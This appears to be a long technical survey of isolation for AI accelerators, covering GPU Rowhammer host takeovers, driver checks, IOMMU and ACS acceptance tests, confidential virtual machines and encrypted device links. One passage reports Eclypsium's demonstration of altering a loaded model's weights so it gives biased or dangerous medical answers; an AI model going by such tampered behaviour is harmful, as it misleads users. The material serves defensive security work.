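The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that, with ECC on, the attack took over the host on all four card models tested, but the GPUThor paper shows this only for the A6000. The cloud provider hosting the other three cards did not let customers turn ECC on. The researchers found no bit flips on the cards they tested that had HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory.

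NVIDIA learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and asked the researchers not to publish until 25 August. It issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web. According to OSG's summary of the notice, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors, reviewing how tenants share GPUs, and using data-centre products where customers need more assurance.

NVIDIA states that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. This is true of the attack that used detected errors, but it overstates the protection against the attack that used the silent error. OSG correctly adds that a driver update alone does not fully fix a hardware problem, but a driver that checked the GPU's data could still close the demonstrated path from the GPU to the host. OSG's summary does not identify a driver version that adds those checks.

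### What the driver adds to the trusted computing base

If the driver acts on unchecked data from the device, the host's safety depends on that device. The host's trusted computing base then includes the accelerator's firmware, its memory management unit, and the physical reliability of its memory chips. The comparison of adversaries in the first section listed a compromised accelerator's firmware as needing no trust, which is true only if the host's driver can safely handle every value the device might write.

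Checking the firmware's signature or measurement would not have exposed GPUBreach, because the attack changed only the data that the firmware and driver exchanged.

The table compares four defences with the attacks above. The researchers did not test most of these combinations, so the entries are based on how each attack worked.

| Defence | Thunderclap's attack on FreeBSD | Host takeover in GPUBreach and GPUThor | What remains possible |
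|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and check device data | Works if the kernel also stops taking code addresses from shared memory | Stops it if the checks are complete | False values that are within the allowed range |
| Isolate the driver | Helps only if the kernel does not reuse the shared buffers | Confines the first break-in to the driver | Attacks from the driver on the kernel |
| Share less memory | Stops it if control information moves to separate pages | Does not stop it, because the driver needs the buffers | Misuse of the remaining buffers |
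| Protect the GPU's page tables | No effect | Stops it if the protection also detects multiple bit flips | Other ways to take control of the GPU |

### Copying and checking every value

*GPUBreach* recommends that the driver treat all data from the GPU as untrusted, copy it to memory that the GPU cannot reach, and check the copy before using it. The driver has to copy the data before checking it because the GPU can change shared memory at any time.

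Suppose a device reports a message of 200 bytes and the driver has a 256-byte buffer. The driver checks the length in shared memory and accepts it, but the device then changes the length to 4,000. If the driver reads the length again when it copies the message, it writes far past the end of the buffer. The driver can prevent this by copying the length out of shared memory before checking it, then using only that copy.

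Control messages are small, so copying them should cost little. Model weights can stay in shared memory if the driver does not interpret them.

Checking is harder than copying because the developer has to know which values are valid. A simple comparison catches a length that exceeds the buffer, but not a false report that a job has finished or a valid identifier that belongs to another job. It is safer to keep code addresses out of shared memory, as Linux did in the Thunderclap tests. The release version of the driver must also include the checks.

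Writing the driver in a memory-safe language such as Rust would add range checks automatically, so an oversized length would normally cause an error instead of corrupting memory. The device could still supply false values within the range, and any code that bypasses the language's protections would still need manual checks.

### Isolating the driver

Another approach is to isolate the driver so that, if it fails, the failure is less likely to spread to the kernel. The driver runs in its own process or virtual machine, with its own memory, and can call only a limited set of functions. *SoK* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 20 driver isolation systems and examines how a compromised driver could still attack the kernel.

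Nearly all the systems stop the driver from changing the kernel's private memory directly. But the kernel still has to use data from the driver, and only a few systems check any of it. Isolating the driver therefore moves the problem of untrusted data from the device-driver boundary to the driver-kernel boundary.

Huang and colleagues examined 11 Linux drivers, assuming basic isolation, and found an average of 33 weaknesses per driver, with more than 100 in some large drivers. The average fell to about 28 when they added control-flow integrity, which restricts a program to the sequences of steps its code allows. They also wrote small attack programs for a random sample of the weaknesses, and between 60% and 100% succeeded, depending on the type.

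None of the 11 drivers was for an AI accelerator. The study also left the driver-device interface for future work, so it does not show how easily a compromised GPU could take over an isolated driver.

Isolating the driver would have forced the attacker in GPUBreach to find a second flaw to reach the kernel, but other users of the GPU would still be exposed because the driver controls all of the GPU's memory. A compromised driver could also escape its isolation by instructing the GPU to read or write host memory, so software outside the driver has to control the IOMMU's tables.

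Assigning a whole GPU to a virtual machine provides similar isolation with existing tools. The main GPU driver then runs in the guest, so a hostile GPU that exploits it takes over the guest's kernel instead of the host's. The host still depends on its hypervisor, and *Making the remaining trusted code smaller and proving it correct* covers how small the hypervisor can be. This doesn't help tenants who share one GPU through containers, because they all depend on the same driver.

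### Sharing less memory

Markettos and colleagues recommend giving each device its own tables and only the data it needs, with the narrowest permissions that work. Separate tables would have stopped their card from reading another card's traffic on macOS. The kernel can also allocate device buffers apart from its own data, which is a fairly small change.

These measures are harder to apply to GPUs than to network cards. When the researchers recorded memory traffic on a test machine, the network card mostly reused small regions, but a graphics card accessed many small blocks scattered across memory. These blocks were even more scattered when the work did not fit in the card's own memory. A small, fixed pool of buffers is therefore unlikely to suit all of an accelerator's data, though it could suit its control messages.

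Reducing the data that the driver and kernel share also matters. An isolated driver for an Intel network card could reach about 999,000 data fields if the kernel copied everything connected to the records it passed to the driver. Huang and colleagues calculated that the two needed to share 1,983 fields.

### Protecting the accelerator's page tables

The GPU driver could store page tables away from users' data in GPU memory, making them harder to corrupt with Rowhammer. *GPUBreach* also suggests message authentication codes, short values computed with a secret key that reveal whether the data has changed. The paper predicts that these would stop its attack completely, but neither it nor NVIDIA has demonstrated this on these cards. ECC is available now and makes attacks much slower, so it is still worth turning on.

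Operators can also monitor memory errors, but a lack of warnings doesn't prove that the GPU is safe. Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand. The GPU also replaces faulty rows only when ECC detects an uncorrectable error, so silent errors don't trigger a replacement.

Protecting the page tables would help both the host and the tenants on the same GPU, while checks in the driver can help only the host. But it addresses only one way of taking over a GPU. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could give an attacker the same access to the driver's buffers, so the driver still needs its own checks.

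NVIDIA is best placed to add those checks, although a large operator could review the kernel part of the driver, which is open source. Until the checks are in place, an operator with untrusted tenants should give each tenant a whole GPU in a separate virtual machine, with ECC on and the IOMMU in translated mode.

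## Checking that the isolation is in force

An IOMMU setting that is too loose can go unnoticed for as long as the server is in use, because everything still runs, often slightly faster, and nobody complains. Engineers soon fix a setting that is too strict, because the accelerator times out, the workload stops and a customer complains. Ordinary monitoring is designed to detect slowdowns and failures, so somebody has to check for loose settings deliberately.

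### The checks in order

The order matters because the mode of a device means nothing if the firmware has hidden the IOMMU from the operating system.

| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Firmware setting | The owner has asked for the IOMMU and for DMA protection during boot | Whether the firmware acted on the request, which it did not in VU#382314 |
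| 2. Operating system's report | The kernel found IOMMUs and started them | Whether the firmware's tables listed every IOMMU |
| 3. Mode of each device | The kernel chose translated mode for the device | Whether the driver maps more memory than the device needs |
| 4. Device groups | The kernel judged the devices separable when it found them | Whether the ACS settings have changed since |
| 5. ACS state on every port | Redirection is on at this moment | Whether the switch follows its settings |
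| 6. ATS state | Which devices may send requests marked as already translated | Whether those requests contain genuine translations |
| 7. Invalidation policy | The kernel flushes old translations before the driver frees the memory | Whether the kernel sends every flush that the hardware needs |
| 8. Fault log | Recording is on, and somebody has explained each refused access | Whether the IOMMU allowed an access it should have refused |

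Several of these readings are easy to misinterpret. On Intel servers, Linux prints "IOMMU enabled" when it reads the boot option that requests the IOMMU, before looking for the hardware, so the message can appear on a server whose firmware hides the IOMMU. The list of IOMMUs the kernel builds later is better evidence, and comparing it with the list from an identical server can reveal a missing unit.

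The IOMMU's own status register is better still, because it shows whether translation is on. A diagnostic program that reads this register before the operating system loads would have exposed the fault in VU#382314. On a running Intel system, Linux can display the register and the translation tables if the kernel includes debugging support for this.

Linux labels each device group with its mode. "DMA" means translated mode with immediate invalidation, "DMA-FQ" translated mode with deferred invalidation, and "identity" passthrough. The administrator should read the label for every group, because the boot option sets only a default. For example, in several recent versions, Linux's AMD IOMMU driver could choose passthrough for devices that support PASIDs even when the default was translated mode.

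While a virtual machine is using a device, the label describes the host's default, not the virtual machine's tables. The default matters because Linux restores it when the virtual machine shuts down. If the label is "identity" and a tenant has altered the accelerator's firmware, the accelerator may be able to reach all of the host's memory before the next tenant arrives.

Each port lists the ACS features it supports and, separately, those currently on. NVIDIA's NCCL guide suggests checking for active source validation as a sign that ACS might be enabled. That is a reasonable first search, but it would mislead at the root port above the GPU on Grace Blackwell systems, where source validation should be off and redirection on. An administrator therefore has to compare every setting with the expected value for that type of port.

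NVIDIA provides a tool that makes this comparison on Grace Blackwell systems after a reboot. The device's driver must be attached before the tool runs. Otherwise, the device may not yet be in the right IOMMU group, and the result can be misleading.

The usual check for whether ATS is enabled relies on the device's own report, but compromised firmware could report that ATS is off when it is on. The device's entry in the IOMMU's tables is more reliable because the device does not control it.

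### Testing behaviour with a refused access

Most of these checks read a setting, which can differ from what the hardware does. *Mior* (2026), an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines, is an extreme case. The researchers rerouted the memory reads and writes of AMD's security processor to a device they controlled. The processor's initialisation checks passed even though the protections in the real memory remained uninitialised. The attack also let a malicious hypervisor forge attestation reports, the signed evidence that a remote customer uses to judge a server.

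Common accelerator tests examine behaviour, but only to confirm that access works. For a healthy server with eight GPUs on PCIe, NVIDIA shows a peer-access table in which all 56 entries are "OK". If two tenants have four GPUs each, 32 of those entries describe access between tenants, where "OK" would mean that isolation has failed. NVIDIA also describes settings that stop NCCL from using direct transfers, which help to diagnose faults. These settings provide no isolation, because they change only the library's behaviour and leave the hardware path open.

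A negative test checks that the hardware blocks memory accesses that it should refuse. It needs a test device that the server's owner has authorised, such as a programmable card, and an isolated machine with no customer data. If the isolation is missing, the test will corrupt the machine's memory.

1. The operating system maps one buffer for the test device. It also fills a separate page with a known pattern and leaves that page unmapped.
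2. The device writes to the buffer. This has to succeed, because otherwise a later refusal might only mean that the device is broken.
3. The device tries to read and write the unmapped page, using the page's physical address. That address would work if translation were off, so a refusal is informative.
4. The tester examines the page, the data that the device received and the fault log.

| Unmapped page | Fault log | Conclusion |
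|---|---|---|
| Neither read nor changed | Matching record | Pass |
| Neither read nor changed | No record | Inconclusive, since the request may never have left the device or recording may be off |
| Read or changed | No record | Fail, since the request got past the IOMMU or the IOMMU allowed it |
| Read or changed | Matching record | Fail, since the IOMMU refused one request but another got through |

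The same method works for other boundaries. The tester can check the invalidation policy by unmapping a buffer and having the device immediately try to access it again, or check the switch by directing the device at a neighbour's memory. Liu and colleagues ran several such tests on their RISC-V system.

Passing a negative test applies only to the device, slot, addresses and software version tested. Running these tests on every production server would be impractical, so an operator can run them on one machine of each configuration and compare the other machines' settings with that machine's.

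### What fault records show

A fault record normally identifies the device, the address, the type of access and the reason for the refusal. For the refused write to 0x80A08123 in the first section's worked translation, an Intel IOMMU would record device 3b:00.0 (bus 59 is 3b in base 16), a write, the page at 0x80A08000 and the lack of write permission. The record would not show which byte within the page the accelerator tried to change.

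The faulting address often suggests the cause. An address just past the end of a buffer points to a wrong length in the driver or the accelerator's firmware. If the address was mapped until just before the fault, the driver probably unmapped the buffer before the device had finished with it. A requester ID that belongs to no known device may come from a bridge that substitutes its own ID, or from a device that is forging one. The fault record alone isn't enough to tell a bug from an attack, so somebody has to investigate both possibilities.

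An empty log is weak evidence of isolation for several reasons:

- In passthrough mode the IOMMU rarely refuses anything, so the least protected servers tend to have the cleanest logs.
- Intel, AMD and RISC-V table entries can each contain a setting that suppresses some or all fault records for one device.
- The hardware discards new records when its log is full, and Linux limits how many it prints in a short time.
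- Traffic that a switch delivers directly from one device to another never reaches the IOMMU.
- The device may simply not have tried anything forbidden.

A negative test resolves most of these doubts, because the tester knows that one record should appear in the logs. Any change to how the system collects its logs is a good reason to run the test again.

### An acceptance check for eight accelerators and two tenants

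A hypothetical Intel server runs Linux and has eight accelerators and eight network cards. Each of its four PCIe switches connects two accelerators and two network cards. Tenant A's virtual machine gets all the devices below the first two switches, and tenant B's gets all the devices below the other two. The 16 switch ports above the devices and the four root ports above the switches each have ACS settings, making 20 ports in total.

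| Check | Expected result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware setting | IOMMU on, DMA protection during boot on | As expected |
| Operating system's report | The same IOMMUs as on the reference server | As expected |
| Mode | Translated as the host's default for all 16 devices | As expected |
| Device groups | 16 groups with one device each | As expected |
| ACS | Source validation, redirection of requests and replies, and upstream forwarding on at all 20 ports; direct translated peer-to-peer on at the 16 switch ports | All settings off at all 20 ports |
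| ATS | On at the eight network cards, off at the eight accelerators | As expected |
| Invalidation | Immediate | As expected |
| Fault log | Recording on for all 16 devices, no unexplained records | As expected |
| Links between accelerators | Two separate partitions of four | As expected |
| Negative test on the reference server | Access to the other tenant's memory refused and recorded | As expected |

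The ACS line fails because something cleared redirection after Linux formed the device groups. If redirection had been off when Linux formed them, the devices below each switch would have shared a group, but there are 16 separate groups.

The likely causes are therefore a start-up script from when the server ran without virtual machines, a vendor's package that forces ACS off, or an engineer who cleared the settings by hand while investigating a slow transfer. Every setting is off at every port, which suggests one of the scripts that vendors publish for bare-metal servers.

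The failure puts both tenants at risk, even though they share no switch. If no port performs source validation, a compromised device in tenant B's virtual machine could use the requester ID of one of tenant A's devices to reach tenant A's memory.

A speed test would probably not have revealed the problem. The network cards use ATS, so they have a direct path to the accelerators whether ACS is configured correctly or is off altogether. The negative test missed it too, because the reference server did not have the script.

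To repair the server, the administrator removes the script or package that changed the settings, because restoring them by hand would work only until the script ran again. The administrator then restarts the machine and repeats every check, since a restart can change other results. On the reference server, the tester should add a request with a false requester ID to the negative tests. The port should reject that request before it reaches the IOMMU, so the error should appear in the PCIe error log, not the IOMMU's fault log.

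### How settings drift

A server that passes these checks today may fail them later. A firmware update can reset options to their factory values. A new kernel can change the default for the IOMMU mode or for invalidation, as has happened in both upstream Linux and Ubuntu. A package installed for another purpose can include a script that clears ACS.

On Grace Blackwell, the boot option that NVIDIA uses for ACS identifies each port by its bus, device and function numbers. Adding a card can change the bus numbers, and the option may then apply one port's settings to another port or to none. NVIDIA notes that its ACS recommendations for these systems differ from those in earlier versions of the same document, so an operator needs to record which version the expected results came from.

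Performance tuning tends to weaken isolation. An engineer who has to speed up a slow cluster may try passthrough mode or disable ACS, find that the job runs faster, and leave the change in place. Few engineers have as strong a reason to tighten the settings.

An operator can counter this by running the read-only checks every time a server starts and refusing to place tenants on a server whose results differ from the expected list. A setting that is too loose then makes the server unavailable, just as one that is too strict does, so somebody will fix it. Settings can also change while the server is running, so the checks should run again at intervals and before each new tenant.

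### Tampering after the checks have passed

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an attacker could do to a model after a server has loaded it. Its report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes weights as part of "a live execution environment" once they are in host or GPU memory. A component with enough privileges can then change them, even though the file on disk passed verification. According to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), the report lists firmware, memory controllers, management processors and I/O devices among the parts that control a running model, and the host machine is the easiest target.

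The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes the demonstration's two examples in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, altered weights raised the probability a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home. Eclypsium said such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells monitoring for AI infrastructure, and in December 2025 it announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) states that NVIDIA was also its partner in the demonstration. However, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, according to 何.

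The examples show how much harm altered weights can do, but they don't show that attackers can easily get the access they need. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block these routes. The IOMMU is one such protection against attacks from a device, so NVIDIA's reply is reassuring only for servers where someone has confirmed that the IOMMU is working. It would not stop an attacker who already controls the host's kernel.

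### Finding errors before manufacture

An operator's checks can find a wrong setting but will rarely find a mistake in the chip's design. For instance, two devices that produce the same stream ID share permissions even if every setting is correct. Designers have to look for such errors before manufacture, when fixing them does not require a new version of the chip.

*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a survey by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues from a 2025 conference on chip testing, describes the main verification methods. Before manufacture, engineers can analyse the code that describes the circuit, use formal verification to prove that the design always has a stated property, or use fuzzing, which feeds the simulated circuit many varied inputs. These methods find errors early, but they do not scale well to large designs and generally cannot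 examine combinations of attacks.

Several of the tools also depend on knowing the attack in advance. SoFI, for example, assesses whether an attacker could break a circuit's security properties by inducing faults, but it may misjudge an entirely new way of inducing them. The researchers' own work on multi-tenant accelerators simulates Rowhammer and other faults to see how they could corrupt a model's answers. The researchers call this work preliminary because it examines the model and not its implementation on a particular accelerator.

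After the first chips arrive, engineers can test at full speed but see much less of what happens inside them. Companies then rely on penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, and the results depend heavily on the specialists' skill.

Islam and colleagues found that most of this research concerns GPUs, with little on Google's TPUs or newer chips for language models. They found no standard platform for testing the security of AI accelerators, since existing tools mainly test performance and general correctness. The survey does not cover the IOMMU or how an accelerator labels its memory requests. A buyer who depends on those labels to separate tenants should therefore ask the manufacturer which properties it verified, such as whether one tenant's memory requests can ever leave the chip with another tenant's PASID.

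## Taking the host software out of the trusted computing base

A server's operator can check the IOMMU by reading its registers and by having a test device attempt a forbidden access, but a tenant renting a virtual machine on that server can do neither. In an ordinary cloud, the hypervisor writes the IOMMU's tables, so a dishonest operator, or an attacker who has taken over the hypervisor, can give a device access to any page of the tenant's memory without the tenant noticing. The hypervisor can also read that memory directly through the processor. A tenant who distrusts the host therefore needs protection that the host's software cannot disable.

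### Confidential virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines provide that protection on the processor's side. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX, and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), whose confidential VMs are called realms. The hypervisor still decides when the machine runs and which physical pages it gets, but the hardware encrypts those pages and stops the hypervisor from reading them or changing them undetected.

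The hypervisor must not have free control of the record of which pages belong to which virtual machine, because a hostile hypervisor would falsify it. On AMD, the processor's hardware protects the record. The hypervisor can assign pages only through a special instruction, and the virtual machine has to confirm each page before using it. Firmware on a separate security processor helps set up and start the virtual machine. On Intel, the TDX module, which is Intel-signed software running in a protected processor mode, manages the record. Arm divides the work between the monitor, the most privileged firmware on the chip, and the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a small hypervisor that keeps realms apart.

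The tenant also needs evidence that these protections are in place, which attestation provides. It extends the firmware measurements made during start-up to the code that starts the confidential virtual machine, and signs the result with a key that only genuine chips hold. The tenant checks the signed result before sending secrets such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

By default, none of the three technologies lets a device access a confidential virtual machine's private memory. This default is fail-safe because a wrong or malicious IOMMU entry no longer exposes the memory, but it also blocks the tenant's own GPU.

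### Encrypted copies in shared memory

The first workaround kept the rule and passed encrypted data through memory that anyone can read. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this method for both GPU generations. The virtual machine encrypts the data and copies it to a shared page. The GPU fetches the page by DMA and decrypts the data inside its own protected memory, and results return the same way. The shared pages are called bounce buffers. Linux also uses bounce buffers to keep unrelated data away from a device, but here encryption provides the protection.

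The method does not require trusting the tables that the host writes for those buffers. If the hypervisor maps a shared page to another device, that device gets ciphertext. If the hypervisor removes the mapping, the transfer fails but no data leaks.

Copying and encrypting data take time. In *ACAI*, a research design from ETH Zurich, Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues count three copies and two rounds of software encryption or decryption per transfer. A GPU that could read private memory directly would need one copy and no software encryption.

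The method also rules out some features that AI software relies on. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between network cards and GPU memory, as incompatible with confidential computing. Programs cannot pin memory they have already allocated, and Multi-Process Service does not work either. On the H100, each transfer uses a counter value that must never repeat under the same key. When the counter runs out, transfers stop until somebody changes the key or restarts the virtual machine. Stopping is safer than reusing a value, but long-running services have to plan for the interruption.

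Hopper's mode for running eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine encrypts traffic to the CPU but not traffic between the GPUs. Anyone who can tap the links between GPUs can read activations and weights.

### Attaching a device directly, step by step

Direct attachment lets the GPU access private memory after the tenant has checked the GPU. Three standards cover most of the process. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets a device prove its identity and report its firmware. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential virtual machine. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area such as a confidential virtual machine.

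1. **Identify the device.** The processor's trusted code opens an SPDM session. The device presents a certificate and signs a report on its firmware and configuration.
2. **Encrypt the link.** The trusted code places matching IDE keys in the device and in the root port. A switch between them only forwards ciphertext.
3. **Lock the configuration.** The device freezes settings such as the address ranges through which software controls it. Otherwise, the hypervisor could redirect the tenant's commands to memory of its own.
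4. **Set up the translation.** Trusted code makes sure that the device's requests can reach only its owner's private memory.
5. **Admit the device.** The tenant's virtual machine examines the report and accepts or rejects the device. After acceptance, the device marks its requests for private memory with a bit that the IOMMU takes into account.

A TDISP device is in one of four states: unlocked, locked, running or error. If the host changes a locked setting, the device enters the error state and stops working on private data. The operator can still interrupt the tenant's work, but cannot reconfigure the device without the tenant being able to detect it.

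In ACAI, the trusted code sets the encryption keys before it reads the device's report. If it read the report first, an operator could let a genuine card pass the check and then swap it for another before the keys were set. Because the keys are already in place, a replacement card cannot decrypt anything.

IDE also protects against forged requester IDs. The root port chooses the key by requester ID, so a packet with a forged ID fails to decrypt and the port discards it. The tenant no longer has to rely on the operator's ACS settings for this protection.

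### Who writes the tables on AMD, Intel and Arm

TDISP defines how the device behaves but leaves the processor's side to each manufacturer. AMD's version is SEV-TIO, Intel's is TDX Connect, and Arm's is a device assignment extension to CCA. They differ mainly in step 4.

| Technology | Trusted code on the host | Who writes the tables for private memory | What stops a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
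| AMD SEV-TIO | Firmware on the security processor | Apparently the hypervisor | The IOMMU's check of who owns each page |
| Intel TDX Connect | The TDX module | The TDX module, at the hypervisor's request | The module's own checks |
| Arm device assignment | The RMM and the monitor | The RMM | The RMM's own checks, and a hardware check on the type of memory |

AMD's confidential virtual machines already leave the processor's page tables to the hypervisor and rely on the ownership record to catch false entries. SEV-TIO seems to extend that arrangement to devices. Kardashevskiy, who develops Linux's support for SEV-TIO, explains in the notes to one of his patches that the security processor manages the trust relationship. The hypervisor can then write any entry, so isolation depends on the hardware check being right every time.

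Intel and Arm keep the hypervisor away from these tables, so the trusted code must contain the logic to manage them. Intel (2023) assigned SPDM management to a separate confidential virtual machine, adding a component to trust. Intel's design has since changed, and in September 2026 the company listed a new interface for a simplified TDX Connect architecture. *Adding hardware ownership tags as a second check* explains the hardware checks on AMD and Arm.

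### What ships in late 2026

Established products use encrypted copies. NVIDIA's notes from August 2025 list support for them on Hopper GPUs, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, with AMD or Intel processors. At that point, a confidential virtual machine could use only one Blackwell GPU. That limit no longer applies in practice to the B200, whose links between GPUs have encryption hardware. A user on the NVIDIA Developer Forums confirmed that eight-GPU systems work with the 590 driver.

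Direct attachment has been slower to arrive because every part of the path must support it. The GPU and the processor both need TDISP and IDE, and any switch between them must pass IDE traffic through. Intel announced that its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect and that NVIDIA planned support on Blackwell. However, Intel said the host's operating system would probably not be ready until later in 2025. SecurityWeek noted that neither NVIDIA nor Microsoft gave a date.

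The Linux kernel shows how far the software had come by spring 2026:

- Version 6.19 added device authentication and AMD's link encryption but only skeleton support for TDISP, according to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*. Williams, who submitted the code, mentioned three vendors' implementations, of which the kernel took one.
- In February, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, posted AMD's code for locking and accepting a device. This is the second of four planned phases, and secure DMA belongs to the third.
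- In March, Xu (2026) posted the second version of Intel's code for link encryption, a set of 31 patches.

These dates do not rule out an earlier product, because a vendor can ship its own kernel ahead of the public one. NVIDIA's instructions for Intel hosts are already written for such a kernel. It remains unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale can read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly over PCIe.

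NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, combines the company's own processors and GPUs in one rack and went into production in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it encrypts data travelling between GPUs and processors. This alone does not prove direct attachment, because systems that use encrypted copies also encrypt that data. A tenant should assume encrypted copies unless the current release notes list TDISP for the exact GPU, processor and driver.

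### ACAI and the two sets of tables

Researchers worked on direct attachment for Arm well before Arm processors with CCA were available. Sridhara and colleagues first released ACAI in May 2023. That version kept the shared data in ordinary memory, with extra protection, because CCA did not then let PCIe devices access private memory. The version they presented at USENIX Security 2024 uses private memory and builds on Arm's device assignment extension.

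Any such design has two sets of tables leading to the same memory, one for the processor and one in the SMMU for the device, and has to keep them consistent. Suppose a realm's buffer has the guest address G and lies in physical page P. If the processor's table maps G to P while the SMMU's table maps it to another page, the realm and its GPU read different data at the same address. An attacker could use that to feed the GPU false inputs. In ACAI, Sridhara and colleagues therefore define five invariants, rules that must hold at all times.

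| Invariant | What it means for page P | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The GPU has a unique identity that no other device can forge | Another device poses as the GPU and reads P |
| Exclusive ownership | Only one realm can configure and use the GPU | A second tenant sends it commands |
| Owner binding | The processor's table and the SMMU's table both send G to P | The realm and the GPU see different data |
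| One guest address per page | No other guest address, in this realm or another, leads to P | Another tenant's realm reads P |
| No overlap between devices | No other accelerator's table leads to P | Another tenant's GPU reads P |

The monitor enforces these rules by making the SMMU's tables and registers inaccessible to the hypervisor. If the hypervisor tries to write to them, the processor blocks the write and passes control to the monitor. The hypervisor can request changes, but the monitor accepts only those on a list of safe settings. The list excludes ATS, which would let a device bypass these tables.

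When a realm wants its GPU to use a buffer, the RMM looks up the physical pages in the realm's own table and checks that no other device has them. The monitor then adds the same mappings to the SMMU's table, so the two tables' mappings for the buffer start out matching. CCA does not let the hypervisor take a page back while the realm is using it. When the realm shuts down, the monitor deletes the device's entry, the SMMU clears its cached translations, and the hardware erases the pages before the hypervisor gets them back.

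Arm's extension would have let the RMM manage the SMMU for realms. Sridhara and colleagues chose the monitor instead because some SMMU settings affect every device, and because two programs changing the same SMMU at once can cause errors. The drawback is that a failure in the monitor does more damage than a failure in any other code.

ACAI increased the number of instructions executed by an average of 43.5% for GPU programs and 12.1% for FPGA programs, compared with no protection on either the processor or the accelerator. The instructions were counted on Arm's simulator, and the figures do not measure time. The GPU was a GeForce GTX 460 SE, an old desktop card that the team chose because open-source software supports it. The simulator could not model attestation or the setting of encryption keys. The results show that the design works, but give little indication of the slowdown on a modern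 AI server.

Encrypted copies performed much worse in the same tests, requiring 26.8 times as many instructions for the GPU programs. The paper also estimates the overhead of protecting transfers on processors with built-in encryption support. It describes the remaining gap as two orders of magnitude, but its estimates range from about 10 to 32 times.

Much of ACAI's overhead comes from requesting a mapping for each buffer separately. A faster variant maps all of the realm's memory for the GPU at the start. This improved GPU performance by 26%, but it also lets a compromised GPU reach everything in the realm.

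### CAGE and Portal

Two later designs place the trusted code differently from ACAI. In *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) extend CAGE, a system they first presented in 2024. They object that ACAI puts the whole accelerator driver and its supporting software inside the realm, where the tenant has to trust them.

CAGE leaves the driver on the untrusted host. The driver prepares a stub task, which has the structure of a real task but no secret data. The monitor checks the task's code and description against a signature from the tenant, replaces the empty buffers with the real ones and starts the accelerator. While the task runs, the monitor blocks all other access to the accelerator's controls. It also gives the SMMU a separate protection table for each realm, so the accelerator can reach only the memory of the realm whose task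 it is running.

Portal, by Sang, Lee and colleagues, targets phones and other mobile devices, where the processor, accelerators and memory share one package. They argue that an attacker cannot easily tap such memory, so the realm and the device can exchange unencrypted data in a region that nobody else can access. They object that ACAI puts SMMU code in the monitor, which enlarges the most sensitive program on the chip. Portal moves that code to a separate realm that does nothing else. An error there could still give a device access to another tenant's shared buffers, but it would not compromise the monitor or the RMM.

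| Design | Where control of device access lies | Trusted code added | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAI | Monitor, with checks in the RMM | 1,588 lines in the monitor, 382 in the RMM, 1,734 in the guest's kernel | 43.5% on GPU programs, 12.1% on FPGA programs |
| CAGE | Monitor | 1,301 lines for GPUs, 140 more for FPGAs | 0.58–5.31% on GPU programs, 9.61–16.30% on FPGA programs |
| Portal | A separate realm | The SMMU's management code, plus new functions in the RMM and the monitor | 9.8%, once |

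The overheads are not comparable, because the teams used different hardware and different baselines. CAGE used a small Mali-T624 GPU built into an Arm development board. This GPU shares the processor's memory, so it avoids the copying that a separate card needs.

CAGE would be the hardest to bring to an AI server because its monitor has to understand how each accelerator's tasks are structured, and the accelerator runs only one confidential task at a time. Portal's central assumption fails on a server, since a data-centre GPU is usually a separate device whose traffic crosses links that an operator could tap. Portal's separate realm for the SMMU would still be useful there.

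Later industry work is closer to ACAI than to CAGE. AMD, Intel, Arm and RISC-V developers are building common Linux infrastructure in which the confidential virtual machine itself runs the driver and accepts the device.

### Flaws in the encrypted link

In December 2025, CERT/CC published *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification*, which describes three flaws in the IDE standard itself. Each could make a receiver accept old or wrong data even though the encryption was working.

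| Identifier | What the standard failed to prevent | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | Reordering of encrypted packets | The receiver uses stale data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | Reuse of a request's tag after the request has timed out | A reply reaches the wrong security context |
| CVE-2025-9614 | Incomplete clearing of the link when a device changes owner | The new owner's session processes the old owner's writes |

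The third flaw resembles the late flushes in *Withdrawing a device's access on time*. Software had withdrawn the device from one tenant, but traffic sent before the change was still in transit.

AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) rates each flaw 1.8 out of 10 for severity and lists the EPYC 9005 series as possibly affected. SC Media reports that some of Intel's Xeon 6 processors are affected. NVIDIA reported that it was not affected, and 19 of the 25 organisations in CERT/CC's list had no published status.

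The scores are low because an attacker needs high privileges or physical access. A hostile operator has both, and IDE is meant to protect confidential computing tenants from such an operator, so the low scores should not reassure them much. The flaws are hard to exploit, and no public attack accompanied them, but a tenant planning to use direct attachment should still require firmware that includes the fixes. Because the operating system may not detect the problem, attestation of the firmware version is the practical way to check.

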